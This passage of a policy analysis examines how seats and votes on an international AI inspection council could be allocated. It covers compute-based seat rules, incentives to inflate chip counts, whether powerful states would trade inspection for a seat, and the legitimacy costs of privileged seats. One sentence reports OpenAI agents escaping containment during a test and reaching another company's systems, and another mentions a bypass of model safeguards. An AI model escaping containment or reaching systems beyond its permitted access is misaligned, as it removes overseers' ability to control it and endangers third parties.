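Under the first two rules, G has a secure seat with 3% of computing capacity because its region has little capacity, while D has 8% and no secure seat. Under the chemical-style rule, even C, the third-largest state in the world, has to stand for election because A is in the same region.

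The Antarctic-style test gives seats to more of the inspected states than any other test. It leaves out only G, which has many sites for inspectors to visit but trains no models of its own. It also gives J a permanent seat because J took part from the start.

The monitoring rule has the most surprising result, because it leaves out A and B, the two states that matter most. It awards seats for helping with verification, which sounds like the fairest basis, but A and B host few monitoring sites because neither would trust a laboratory on the other's territory. The real test-ban treaty always counts nuclear capability as well as monitoring stations, and a similar provision here would probably give A and B seats.

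The voting rule also affects who can block a decision. In a body of seven, a two-thirds majority requires five votes, so three members can block, whereas a simple majority requires four votes, so it takes four members to block.

Under the IAEA-style rule, A, B, C and G could block anything and could pass anything that needed a simple majority, as the designated members could on the first IAEA Board. Under the chemical-style rule, the three industry members could block a two-thirds decision but not pass one. Under the monitoring rule, H, I and J would have a blocking minority, although none of them would be inspected. If the Antarctic-style council also copied the Antarctic consensus rule, any member could block a decision, including J, which has no computing capacity.

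Together, A and B have 68% of the computing capacity but never more than two votes in seven. Unless decisions require consensus, they need at least one ally to block anything. If votes were weighted by computing capacity, as Intelsat's were eventually weighted by use of its satellites, A could block a two-thirds decision alone, and A and B together could pass one. A and B would therefore have good reason to argue about the weight of votes before seats.

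### Buying chips to earn a vote

Awarding seats for computing capacity gives states a reason to acquire more of it. Ecuador opened an Antarctic station shortly before it successfully applied for a vote under the Antarctic Treaty, and buying chips is easier than building a station.

In the example, D could take C's reserved seat under the IAEA-style rule by adding slightly more than two points of capacity, where one point is 1% of the original world total. C could win the seat back by buying more. Both would end up with more chips, so the rule would cause a small race between them even though the agreement was meant to slow one.

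The incentive to build new clusters is strongest where a rival is close. Under the chemical-style rule, State C would need more than 34 extra points to overtake State A in the North, so it would hardly try. State I would need just over two to overtake State G in the South. Regional seats therefore make a vote easiest to gain in the regions with the least capacity, where new clusters would also add places to inspect.

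An activity test can be cheaper still to meet. Suppose a state qualified for a vote by completing one training run large enough to need monitoring, with the threshold set at 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Chips worth about $500,000 could complete that run in roughly two weeks, and the state would qualify even if the resulting model was useless. A higher threshold would stop such token runs, but then states that wanted a vote would train larger models.

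States could also inflate their chip counts without buying any chips. The 15-seat draft counts broken chips as working until the agency certifies their destruction. This makes sense for inspection because it stops a state from hiding working chips among scrap. But if seats depended on the register, a state might store broken chips to protect its rank. A state could also raise its count by offering companies the best subsidies to move their data centres there.

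Inspection normally gives a state a reason to declare less than it has. Counting declared chips toward a seat would help counter this, because a state that hid some of its chips would weaken its own claim.

The most promising fix builds on this by counting only capacity that is open to verification. Each year the agency would certify which chips its inspectors had been able to check. Suppose C kept three of its ten points in military data centres closed to inspectors. Its count would fall to seven, and D, with all eight of its points open, would take the seat. C could regain it by opening half of the closed capacity, without buying more chips. A seat would then depend on accepting inspection, which it does not at the IAEA or in any of the drafts above.

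The repair works less well on the largest states. State A could close three quarters of its capacity to inspectors and still have 11 points open, enough for one of the top three places. The voluntary offers under the NPT have the same weakness, because each nuclear-weapon state decides how much to show. It would help to require a state to open, say, 90% of its estimated capacity before any of it counts. The agency would need a good independent estimate of the total, perhaps from chip sales, and military sites would be the hardest part to settle.

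A rule that counts verified chips still rewards states for buying more of them, as long as the chips are open to inspection. Designers can weaken that incentive in several ways, each with a drawback.

- They could freeze the ranking at a past date, as the seabed agreement did for the largest economy. Nobody could then buy a seat, but the ranking would soon be out of date.
- They could average capacity over five years, which would make a sudden purchase less useful. A patient government would still gain.
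- They could replace the ranking with a fixed level that qualifies any state for a seat. States above the level would have no reason to keep buying, but those just below it would, and the council could outgrow its seven places.

None of these would reward a state for reducing its capacity, even though such reductions might eventually be a goal of an agreement to limit AI. If seats simply went to the states with the most capacity, a state that destroyed chips under supervision would move closer to losing its seat. The agency could keep counting those chips for several years after they were destroyed. It would have to count only chips that had recently been in verified use, or states would buy old ones cheaply and scrap them for the credit.

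## Would high-compute states accept the trade?

A rule that awards seats for verified chips would work only if governments wanted a seat enough to let inspectors in. They would weigh the seat against everything else in the agreement.

### The comparison a government makes

The main reason for a state to join an AI agreement is that its rivals would stop or limit dangerous training, and inspectors would confirm that they had. Members may also gain access to markets and, as under Belfield's plan, to the best chips. A state with a seat would have more influence over the rules.

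In return, the state risks exposing secrets about its companies' models and its own military projects. It loses time whenever a training run has to wait for approval, and it gives up the freedom to train whatever it likes.

A high-compute state compares the trade with its best alternative. That may be no agreement, which keeps its secrets safe but leaves its rivals unrestrained. For the United States and China, it may be a bilateral deal, which would give each most of the restraint it wants without giving other countries a vote.

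The table shows this comparison for three invented states, P, Q and R. The points are arbitrary, and each state values a seat at 5 points.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified restraint by rivals | +40 | +30 | +20 |
| Market access | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Exposed secrets | −15 | −20 | −35 |
| Delay and lost freedom | −10 | −13 | −10 |
| Total without a seat | +20 | +2 | −20 |
| Best alternative | +5 | +5 | +5 |
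| Margin over the alternative, without a seat | +15 | −3 | −25 |
| Margin with a seat | +20 | +2 | −20 |
| Decision | Joins either way | Joins only with a seat | Refuses either way |

The seat changes only Q's decision, because Q's other terms nearly balance. In general, a seat worth 5 points changes a decision only if the margin without it is between −5 and 0. If every margin from −50 to +50 were equally likely, a seat worth 5 points would change the decision 5% of the time, and a seat worth 20 points would change it 20% of the time.

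Real negotiations probably produce more close decisions than this, because negotiators adjust the terms until reluctant states are nearly willing to sign. A seat can then be the last concession a state needs. Italy tried roughly this when it used its ratification of the NPT to bargain for a seat.

A seat can also decide whether a state joins if that state has a good alternative. If P could get a bilateral deal worth 22 points, its margin without a seat would fall from +15 to −2, so it would join the wider agreement only with a seat.

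The margin also depends on who else joins. Restraint is worth 30 points to Q only if the strongest states are in the agreement. If they stayed out, it might be worth only 5. Q's margin would then be −28, and a seat could not make up the difference. Offering a seat to a middle-sized state is therefore most likely to work after the largest states have committed.

### The case for accepting

The most persuasive argument for accepting is that a seat could make inspection itself less burdensome. The burden depends on the thresholds, the choice of inspectors and the treatment of their findings, and the council in the 15-seat treaty draft would influence all three. A member could oppose a threshold so low that it caught harmless training runs, press for limits on what inspectors may copy, and answer an accusation before the council voted on it.

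Suppose a state expects a 10% chance each year that inspectors will leak secrets worth 200 points, and a 5% chance of a mistaken finding that would do it 100 points of harm. Its expected loss is 20 + 5 = 25 points. If its influence on the council reduced those chances to 7% and 3%, the expected loss would fall to 14 + 3 = 17 points. The seat would therefore save it 8 points, enough to persuade Q to join, but not R.

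The rules that protect one state's secrets also protect its rivals', which can make the rivals' cheating harder to catch. Suppose guaranteed restraint by rivals is worth 50 points to a state, but inspectors have only an 80% chance of catching a cheat, which makes the restraint worth 40 on average. If gentler inspections reduced that chance to 70%, the state would lose 5 of the 8 points it had saved. At 64%, it would lose all 8. A state could avoid this loss only by getting gentler inspections for itself alone, and its rivals on the council would try to stop that.

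One vote also gives a state only limited control. Suppose 15 members decide by simple majority, and each of the other 14 is equally likely to vote either way. A member's own vote changes the result only if the others split seven to seven, which happens about 21% of the time. If each of the others has a 70% chance of voting against it, the figure falls to about 6%. (Real councils vote in blocs, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

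A veto, by contrast, can stop any proposal, so it would be worth far more to the United States or China than an ordinary seat. Each would have a veto on the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose.

A seat is useful even to a member that keeps losing votes, because the member still sees inspectors' findings about its rivals. A government that distrusts those rivals might value this information more than its vote.

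### The case against

The strongest states already have much of the influence a seat would give them. Because an agreement would need both the United States and China, either can demand favourable terms during the drafting and threaten to leave later. A rich member can also withhold money, and missing American payments have disrupted the OPCW.

The United States also has direct control over exports of American chips and can restrict them without any council's approval. On 16 November 2026, for example, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

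A seat also does little to protect secrets. Once an inspector has passed a training method to a rival, no council vote can make it secret again. A large council may even increase the risk, since all 15 members would see the findings under the treaty draft.

The way inspectors monitor a site can protect a state better than a seat on the governing body does. The remote methods that Belfield favours would protect every inspected state, whether or not it had a seat. West Germany and Japan protected their nuclear industries through the terms of safeguards rather than by voting on the IAEA Board.

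Some doubt that inspectors could verify restraint at all. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban was "practically impossible" in technical terms. He cited the secrecy of advanced projects, the number of users and how fast the technology spreads into other systems.

If he is right, the largest benefit in the table disappears. Without its 40 points for restraint, even P would refuse to join, with or without a 5-point seat. His objection is strongest against attempts to track every use of AI. The draft agreements concentrate on chips and large training runs, which are much easier to find, but secret military projects would be a problem for them too.

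Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that an agency modelled on the IAEA would suit AI poorly because private companies lead the field, and data and expertise are easier to obtain than nuclear material. He adds that China, Russia and the United States broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, but that there is no similar established consensus on long-term AI risks. A government that does not think a rival's training run is dangerous will not concede much to stop it.

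Leaders have become more willing to talk about the danger since Nabil wrote, when Rishi Sunak was Britain's prime minister. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump said the problem with "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, was that "it may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### What Washington and Beijing have said

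Neither the United States nor China appears to have offered to admit foreign AI inspectors, with or without a seat. Their public positions differ mainly over who should make the rules.

The Trump administration opposes giving international bodies the role of overseeing AI. In September 2026 a White House official said Washington would press the other G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). At the UN Security Council that month, the American representative spoke against global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations, according to the Russian news site CNews.

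The United States also opposed a mild UN resolution in November. The draft, which Russia introduced in a committee of the General Assembly, would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and support an existing scientific panel and a global dialogue. The committee passed it by 79 votes to 57. (Russian reports, including TASS's, give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47.) The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. The full General Assembly would still need to approve the text in December.

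This vote is poor evidence about whether states would accept inspection, because a state could object to Russia's draft without rejecting every international body. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. But the American position was consistent with the pressure on the G20, and a government that resists new discussion bodies would be hard to persuade to join one with inspectors.

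Washington has been more willing to deal with Beijing directly. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, according to Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Later that month they agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

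On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He described the talks as a way to prevent misunderstandings and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors would find compliance very difficult to check, since a visitor to a military base cannot easily tell whether a person or a program will authorise an attack.

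Trump rejected global AI regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026) and, in the same week, announced "joint guardrails" with Xi for "the two of us". KJZZ reported that he gave no details. His remarks suggest that Washington prefers a bilateral deal to a wider agreement. But the talks so far cover only information that each country chooses to share, so they do not show that either would accept inspection by the other.

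China publicly favours giving other countries a larger role. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that China voted for the UN draft and in October published a "Xiong'an Vision" that calls for UN-centred AI rules. CNews reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the opposing view served some major powers' attempt to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly.

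China has also founded the AI organisation it proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the founders. Brazil and ten African states also signed, according to the Arabic news site Arab48.

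WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions extensive consultation and "joint contribution for shared benefit", but no inspectors, council seats or voting rules. China could therefore gain influence by hosting the organisation without opening its own data centres to inspection.

Xi told a conference in Shanghai the next day that AI should remain under human control. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, and it connects his remarks with American export controls. China might accept some inspection in return for an end to those controls, but it would then be gaining market access, which it could receive without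 a seat.

### Do second-rank powers want seats more?

A second-rank power has substantial AI industry, chip production or computing capacity, but is much weaker in AI overall than the United States or China. Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states are the usual candidates. In theory, a council seat should be worth more to them than to the two leaders. They cannot expect to settle the rules in a private deal with Washington or Beijing, and several may have fewer advanced models with secrets an inspector could expose.

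Britain fits the theory best. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to unite rich countries behind common AI standards. He hopes to agree a "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report. One person familiar with the plan said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. But Burnham would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what form the pact would take. Britain clearly wants more influence over the rules, but it has not said whether it would accept foreign inspectors in return.

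The 15-seat treaty draft offers Britain and France permanent seats, which might encourage them to join. The seats would not encourage either country to cooperate with inspectors afterwards, because keeping them does not depend on cooperation. France has already used a decision right in Euratom to seek less inspection.

India would probably want a seat as well, and it voted for the UN draft. But it has kept its IAEA seat without accepting full safeguards, so an Indian government might reasonably expect the same terms from an AI agency.

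Japan and South Korea also have influence through the chip supply chain, because an agreement that restricted chip exports would need their cooperation. They could use this influence to bargain over inspection terms before joining, much as Japan bargained over inspections before it ratified the NPT.

The Gulf states probably care more about chips and data centres than about votes. In November, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried, KJZZ reported. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which Belfield lists as large chip importers, would have a lot to lose if he carried this out. Guaranteed access to chips and data centres could easily be the largest benefit they got from an agreement. A seat would be a poor substitute for that access, and they might accept an agreement that gave them the access without a seat.

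Other countries also have reason to worry about losing access to American models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A foreign government might want a say in such decisions. An international council could give it a say only if the agreement covered American restrictions on access, and the US would probably resist that more than it would resist an extra seat on the council.

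Second-rank powers split over the UN draft, though more of them might have supported it if they simply wanted stronger international bodies. India and Qatar voted in favour, according to TASS, while Japan voted against. Britain criticised the lack of consensus, and Ireland objected on behalf of the European Union, which includes France. Relations with Washington and Moscow probably explain these positions better than rank does. But the draft offered nobody a council seat, so the vote is only an indirect test of the hypothesis.

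There is decent evidence that some second-rank powers want more influence over AI rules, but almost no evidence that they would accept inspection to get it. Even if offering them seats persuaded them all to join, most of the world's computing capacity might remain outside the agreement. In the invented ten-state agreement, the five inspected states below A and B have only 30% of that capacity between them.

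### Companies that invited evaluators in

Some AI companies have promised to admit outsiders without receiving any decision right in return. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators whatever other companies did. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI, a main competitor of Anthropic, would match the commitment.

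On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", but no court could enforce it, NDTV Profit reported.

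These promises weaken the claim that nobody would give outsiders access to advanced AI without a large reward. The companies own many of the secrets that an inspector might expose, and they apparently think they can manage the risk. OpenAI's response to Anthropic also suggests that a company may allow access because a competitor has done so. Governments might do the same, in which case offering them reciprocal inspection would persuade them better than offering them a seat.

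The comparison with states is limited, though, because a company that makes a voluntary promise can negotiate how much access evaluators get and can withdraw the promise later. It may also expect benefits other than a vote. Outside evaluation could help companies regain public trust or avoid stricter laws after incidents like the one in July, when, according to Biometric Update, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

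An international inspector would be much harder to accept, because the inspector would work for an agency in which rival governments had a say, and refusing an inspection could lead to sanctions. A government must also consider military projects that company evaluators may never see. The pledges therefore resemble the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers more than the full safeguards that Japan accepted.

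American companies would also need their government's permission to admit inspectors from an international agency. The June order to Anthropic applied to foreign customers, who could use the models but had no access to their weights or training methods. Inspectors might need much more access than those customers had.

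## The cost to legitimacy and ways to reduce it

Even if the high-compute states agreed to inspection in return for seats, every other government would still have to decide whether to accept a council on which those states held extra rights. Most countries have few advanced AI chips, but their citizens would also be affected by whatever AI does to jobs, elections and security.

### The objection

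An AI council with designated seats would offer some states roughly this exchange: they accept inspections and get a seat in return. The states whose companies create the risk would then help set the training limits, grant exceptions and judge breaches. In ordinary regulation, a chemical company has to admit safety inspectors without getting a seat on the regulator's board. A country without large data centres would suffer if the training limits were too lax, but would get at most an occasional turn on the council.

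A country's signature on the treaty would not be enough to make the rules legitimate, because the country might have had little choice but to sign. Under the 15-seat treaty draft, a state that stays out may not own large groups of AI chips. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) make a similar point about the World Trade Organization in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. A weak state that would be seriously harmed by staying out hardly joins voluntarily, so its consent does little to justify the rules.

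The privilege could also outlast the reason for it. If better methods let developers reach a dangerous capability with a hundredth of the chips they need now, dangerous projects could appear in many more countries while the original seat holders kept their seats. India's delegate warned in 1956 that a few industrial countries would dominate the IAEA Board, and the share of IAEA members with a Board seat has since halved.

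Such arrangements are hard to undo. *Reforming supranational institutions* (De Vries, Hix and Sorace, 2025) names strict supermajority rules as one obstacle to reforming international organisations. The draft AI agreements have even stricter amendment rules. Any party could block an amendment to the 15-seat draft, and only the United States and China could amend the draft by Scher and colleagues.

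### The reply

A council cannot verify anything unless the states it would inspect take part. If the United States and China stayed out, inspectors could not enter their data centres, even if the vote to send them was fair. Countries without chips would then face the same AI systems with no limits on them. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar argument about weak states in general, which they argue have less to fear from powerful states dominating an institution than from what those states do outside it.

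This is a strong argument for bringing the high-compute states into an agreement, but a weaker one for giving them designated seats. Japan accepted full nuclear safeguards after bargaining over inspection terms, without getting a new seat. If restraint by its rivals is enough to make a state join, the other members get nothing in return for giving it an extra decision right.

Defenders can add that those who carry a duty have a claim to a say in it. An inspected state risks exposing its secrets and has to wait for approvals. Most members face neither burden, so equal votes are not obviously fair. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, points out that under the philosopher Christiano's theory, international law would be illegitimate if states had equal votes but unequal stakes.

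But countries without chips also have a stake in these agreements. A government whose hospitals could lose their computers to an AI-run cyberattack may have more at risk than a company that wants to keep a training method secret. A state's duty to accept inspections gives it a good claim to help decide how inspectors behave and what they may copy. It gives the state a much weaker claim to decide how large a training run may be, because everybody bears the consequences. If a permanent member of the 15-seat council has no chips to inspect, the duty gives it no claim.

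### Buchanan and Keohane's criteria

Buchanan and Keohane ask when a global institution has the right to rule. Their standard requires less than full justice, so that people who disagree about global justice can still share it. They reject the consent of all states as a test because it would give tyrannies a veto. They also reject global democracy as a test because the world lacks the political structures and shared public it would need.

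Their own standard starts from the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. It adds three substantive criteria:

- *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- *Comparative benefit.* It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would provide significantly more without excessive costs of switching.
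- *Institutional integrity.* Its conduct must not differ grossly from its stated procedures and goals.

Finally, outsiders must be able to get enough information to check all this, and to challenge the institution's goals and the choice of who holds it to account. An institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of the three criteria and meets them more fully, so they are not a strict pass-or-fail test.

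Moral acceptability decides little here. A reserved seat violates nobody's basic rights, and Buchanan and Keohane admit that this criterion does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate. (Military strikes on forbidden AI projects, which the 15-seat draft contemplates, would be a much harder case.)

Comparative benefit favours the defenders if the alternative is an agreement without the United States and China. It may favour the critics if both states would have joined with smaller privileges, but nobody can observe whether they would have. *Legitimacy of the Antarctic Treaty System*, a 2021 article that applies the criteria to Antarctica, has the same problem and instead compares the present with the time before the treaty. It finds that freezing the territorial claims changed little, because Antarctica had no sovereign before the treaty and has none now. An AI agency would pass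 this simpler test if its inspectors came to monitor most of the world's large clusters, but passing would not show that the seats were necessary.

Integrity depends on whether inspectors treat the privileged states like everyone else. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund (IMF) systematically relaxed its enforcement for countries with rich and powerful patrons. The two-member council could fail in the same way, since either member could block an inspection of itself.

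The two sides disagree mainly about accountability. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. An AI council could likewise be accountable only to the states with the most chips. A critic could accept that an effective agreement today requires designated seats and still reject a rule that countries outside the council can never reopen. On these criteria, the critic is right to object to permanence, because a privilege is much easier to defend if it expires and its holders have to justify it in public.

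The need to protect secrets makes public justification harder. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, which leads buyers to assume the worst. An AI agency would have to keep training methods secret, but it could publish how many inspections each state received, which ones the state refused, and the reasons for each council vote.

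### What surveys show about acceptance

Several researchers have tested how an institution's rules affect people's acceptance of it. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Respondents rated their confidence in the UN or the IMF from 0 to 10. Each group except the control group first read one favourable sentence about the organisation. The survey covered the UN's work on military conflict and climate change, and the IMF's work on financial crises. The table combines the results for all three issues and gives the sentences as worded for military conflict.

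| Sentence about the UN | Rise in average confidence over the control group |
|---|---|
| Its actions strengthen democracy in affected countries | 0.528 |
| It responds on time | 0.460 |
| It holds its meetings in public | 0.425 |
| Its interventions benefit everyone equally | 0.383 |
| Its actions are effective | 0.368 |
| All countries have an equal say in its decisions | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant. Equal say had the smallest estimated effect, but given the margin of error, the true effect could plausibly be between 0.05 and 0.46, so the exact ranking of the six is uncertain. The largest effect was about the size of the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF.

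A council with unequal votes would thus probably lose some public confidence, and might win it back by meeting in public and acting quickly. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because no participant read about reserved seats or vetoes. Dellmuth and colleagues also expect bad news to have stronger effects than good news, and repeated exposure to have stronger effects than a single sentence. A public that kept hearing the council described as a rich states' club might therefore react more strongly than the participants did. Dellmuth and colleagues cite Tana Johnson's earlier finding that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say.

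People's views also depend on what their own country would get. In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera report a conjoint experiment that asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to judge invented packages of rules. Respondents widely supported keeping or increasing the UN's authority over states, and they favoured organs that would represent citizens more directly. But their preferences varied with whether a reform would increase or reduce their own country's influence. A designated seat would therefore probably seem fairer to people in the countries that held one.

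A council might look less fair to one country if a rival also held a seat. Li argues that Americans may see an international body as less legitimate when a national of a rival superpower has the deciding role. The argument rests on an experiment that varied the nationality of an International Court of Justice judge who broke a tie against the United States. If the argument also applies to councils, a Chinese seat could reduce support for an AI agency in the United States, one of the two countries whose support it most needs.

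The public may care less about the inspectors' powers than about how the council behaves. *Communication about Authority and Purpose* reports a conjoint experiment in Germany and the United States in which information about an organisation's procedures and performance affected people's views more than information about its authority and purpose.

### What countries outside the lead have asked for

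The UN has given every country a place in discussions of AI, but no power to inspect or to vote on anyone's training runs. In September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and invited applications for a scientific panel of 40 experts from all regions. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems* records his promise that every country would have a seat at the table.

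Governments disagree even about this much. A Russian draft supporting both the panel and the dialogue split a General Assembly committee in November 2026, though some of its opponents objected mainly to the procedure.

Developing countries do not vote as a bloc either. According to Nabil, in 2023 India joined Russia and three other states in opposing the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, while Brazil wanted to ban such weapons altogether. A council seat that rotated among developing countries would give them a voice, but its holder would not necessarily speak for the others.

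Guterres has asked for resources as well as influence on their behalf. In Shanghai in July 2026, he said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI (Berker, 2026, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*). He also pointed out that a third of humanity is still offline and that computing power, expertise and investment are concentrated in a few places. He planned to recommend a global fund.

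Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. He called on states to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" with independent and credible oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* lists common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight as possible first steps.

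Speaking to reporters at the close of the summit, he made a more modest request that states *begin discussions* on a framework, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue either version. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

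An inclusive framework could still give some members more votes than others. The demand for independent oversight is harder to reconcile with designated seats, because the inspected states would help supervise their own inspectors.

### Choosing the seat holders in public

The simplest remedy is to award seats according to published data, as the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for its industry seats. A published ranking would let outsiders check whether a council had followed its own rule.

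States would have to reveal roughly how much computing capacity they have, including capacity they would rather hide. Publishing only the ranking would protect some of that information, but outsiders could no longer fully check the ranking. Close cases would still be hard to decide. In the invented ten-state agreement, State C has 10% of computing capacity and State D has 8%. If each estimate could be wrong by two percentage points, the data would not show which of them deserved the seat. Publishing the data would also not resolve a country's objection that chips are the wrong basis for a seat.

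Regular redesignation would stop a state from keeping its seat after it lost its lead. The IAEA's outgoing Board redesignates members every year, but this has changed little. An AI agency could therefore have its secretariat apply the ranking instead, say every four years.

A less secure seat gives a state less reason to join. In the earlier example of three governments weighing an agreement, State Q was 3 points short of joining and valued a seat at 5 points. If Q expected to hold the seat less than 60% of the time, the seat would be worth less than 3 points and Q would stay out.

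Redesignation changes who holds the privilege but leaves the privilege in place. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties that create institutions, which would also reopen the rule that grants the privilege. It is then crucial what happens if states fail to agree. If the old rule continues, its beneficiaries can simply wait, but if it lapses, a dispute could leave the agency without a council. Intelsat's founders chose to let the old rule continue, and the American vote was eventually cut, three years late.

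### Two majorities

Another remedy would require each decision to win both a majority of the high-compute states and a majority of all members. If an agreement had 100 members, eight of them high-compute states, and every member voted, a proposal would need at least 51 votes, including at least five from the high-compute states. Neither the high-compute states nor the rest could then impose a rule on the other.

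The drawback is deadlock, because four high-compute states could block a stricter training limit that 96 members supported. When the danger comes from doing nothing, a rule that makes action difficult favours the states that create the risk. The United States and China might also dislike the arrangement, since neither would have a veto and together they would still need two more high-compute states to block a decision in that group.

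For challenge inspections, the agency could reverse the default, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. An inspection would go ahead unless both majorities voted to stop it. Four high-compute states, or 50 members of any kind, could then keep it going by withholding their votes. Inspectors could start work while the 100 governments debated, so a slow decision would not delay them.

### Limiting the privilege

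States that bear the inspection duties have a claim to a greater say over inspections, so the agency could limit their extra votes to that subject. High-compute states might have extra votes on monitoring equipment, advance notice and the protection of secrets. All members would vote equally on training limits, exceptions and findings of a breach.

But technical choices have political effects. For example, a rule on what inspectors may copy affects how likely they are to detect cheating. If the privileged states could decide which questions were technical, they would have a strong incentive to classify the important ones as technical. The treaty could list the technical matters, as Intelsat's interim agreement listed the 14 decisions that needed extra votes. A fixed list would soon be outdated, though, and the United States or China might want the extra votes mainly for questions that weren't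 on it.

A stronger condition would take the seat away from a state that refused inspection, so that states kept their privilege only while they accepted the burden. None of the older councils has such a rule for its privileged seats. *Legitimacy of the Antarctic Treaty System* proposes a similar rule, under which states whose emissions damage Antarctica would lose their decision rights for a probationary period until they changed their policies. This might be difficult in practice, according to the article.

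Someone would have to decide what counts as refusing an inspection. A state might admit inspectors to a data centre but close one hall for military reasons, and its rivals on the council would be poor judges of whether those reasons were genuine. The secretariat could instead certify that inspectors had lacked access for, say, 30 days. The state would then lose its vote until it let them in.

The sanction would also be hardest to use against the states where it mattered most. A council that suspended the United States or China might drive it out of the agreement and lose access to all its sites. Removal also does not reliably persuade a state to admit inspectors. South Africa kept its enrichment plant closed to them after it was removed in 1977. The rule would still be worth having because other members could no longer complain that a state was judging their compliance while blocking checks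 on its own.

### Sharing the benefits

High-compute states could also offer the others computing time, training and money. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), the UN supports a network of 27 centres for building AI skills in five regions, and Guterres has proposed a fund to go with it. His 2025 proposals included computing credits and shared regional centres. In the experiment by Dellmuth and colleagues, the claim that everyone benefited equally raised confidence slightly more than the claim of an equal say, though the difference is within the margin of error.

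Such help costs money every year, and a donor can withdraw it more easily than the parties to a treaty can take away a vote. The help could also spread the capability the agreement is meant to control, since a regional centre with more than 16 H100s would need monitoring under the draft treaties. Lending computing time on machines that inspectors already watch would avoid most of that problem, but the borrower would still depend on the lender.

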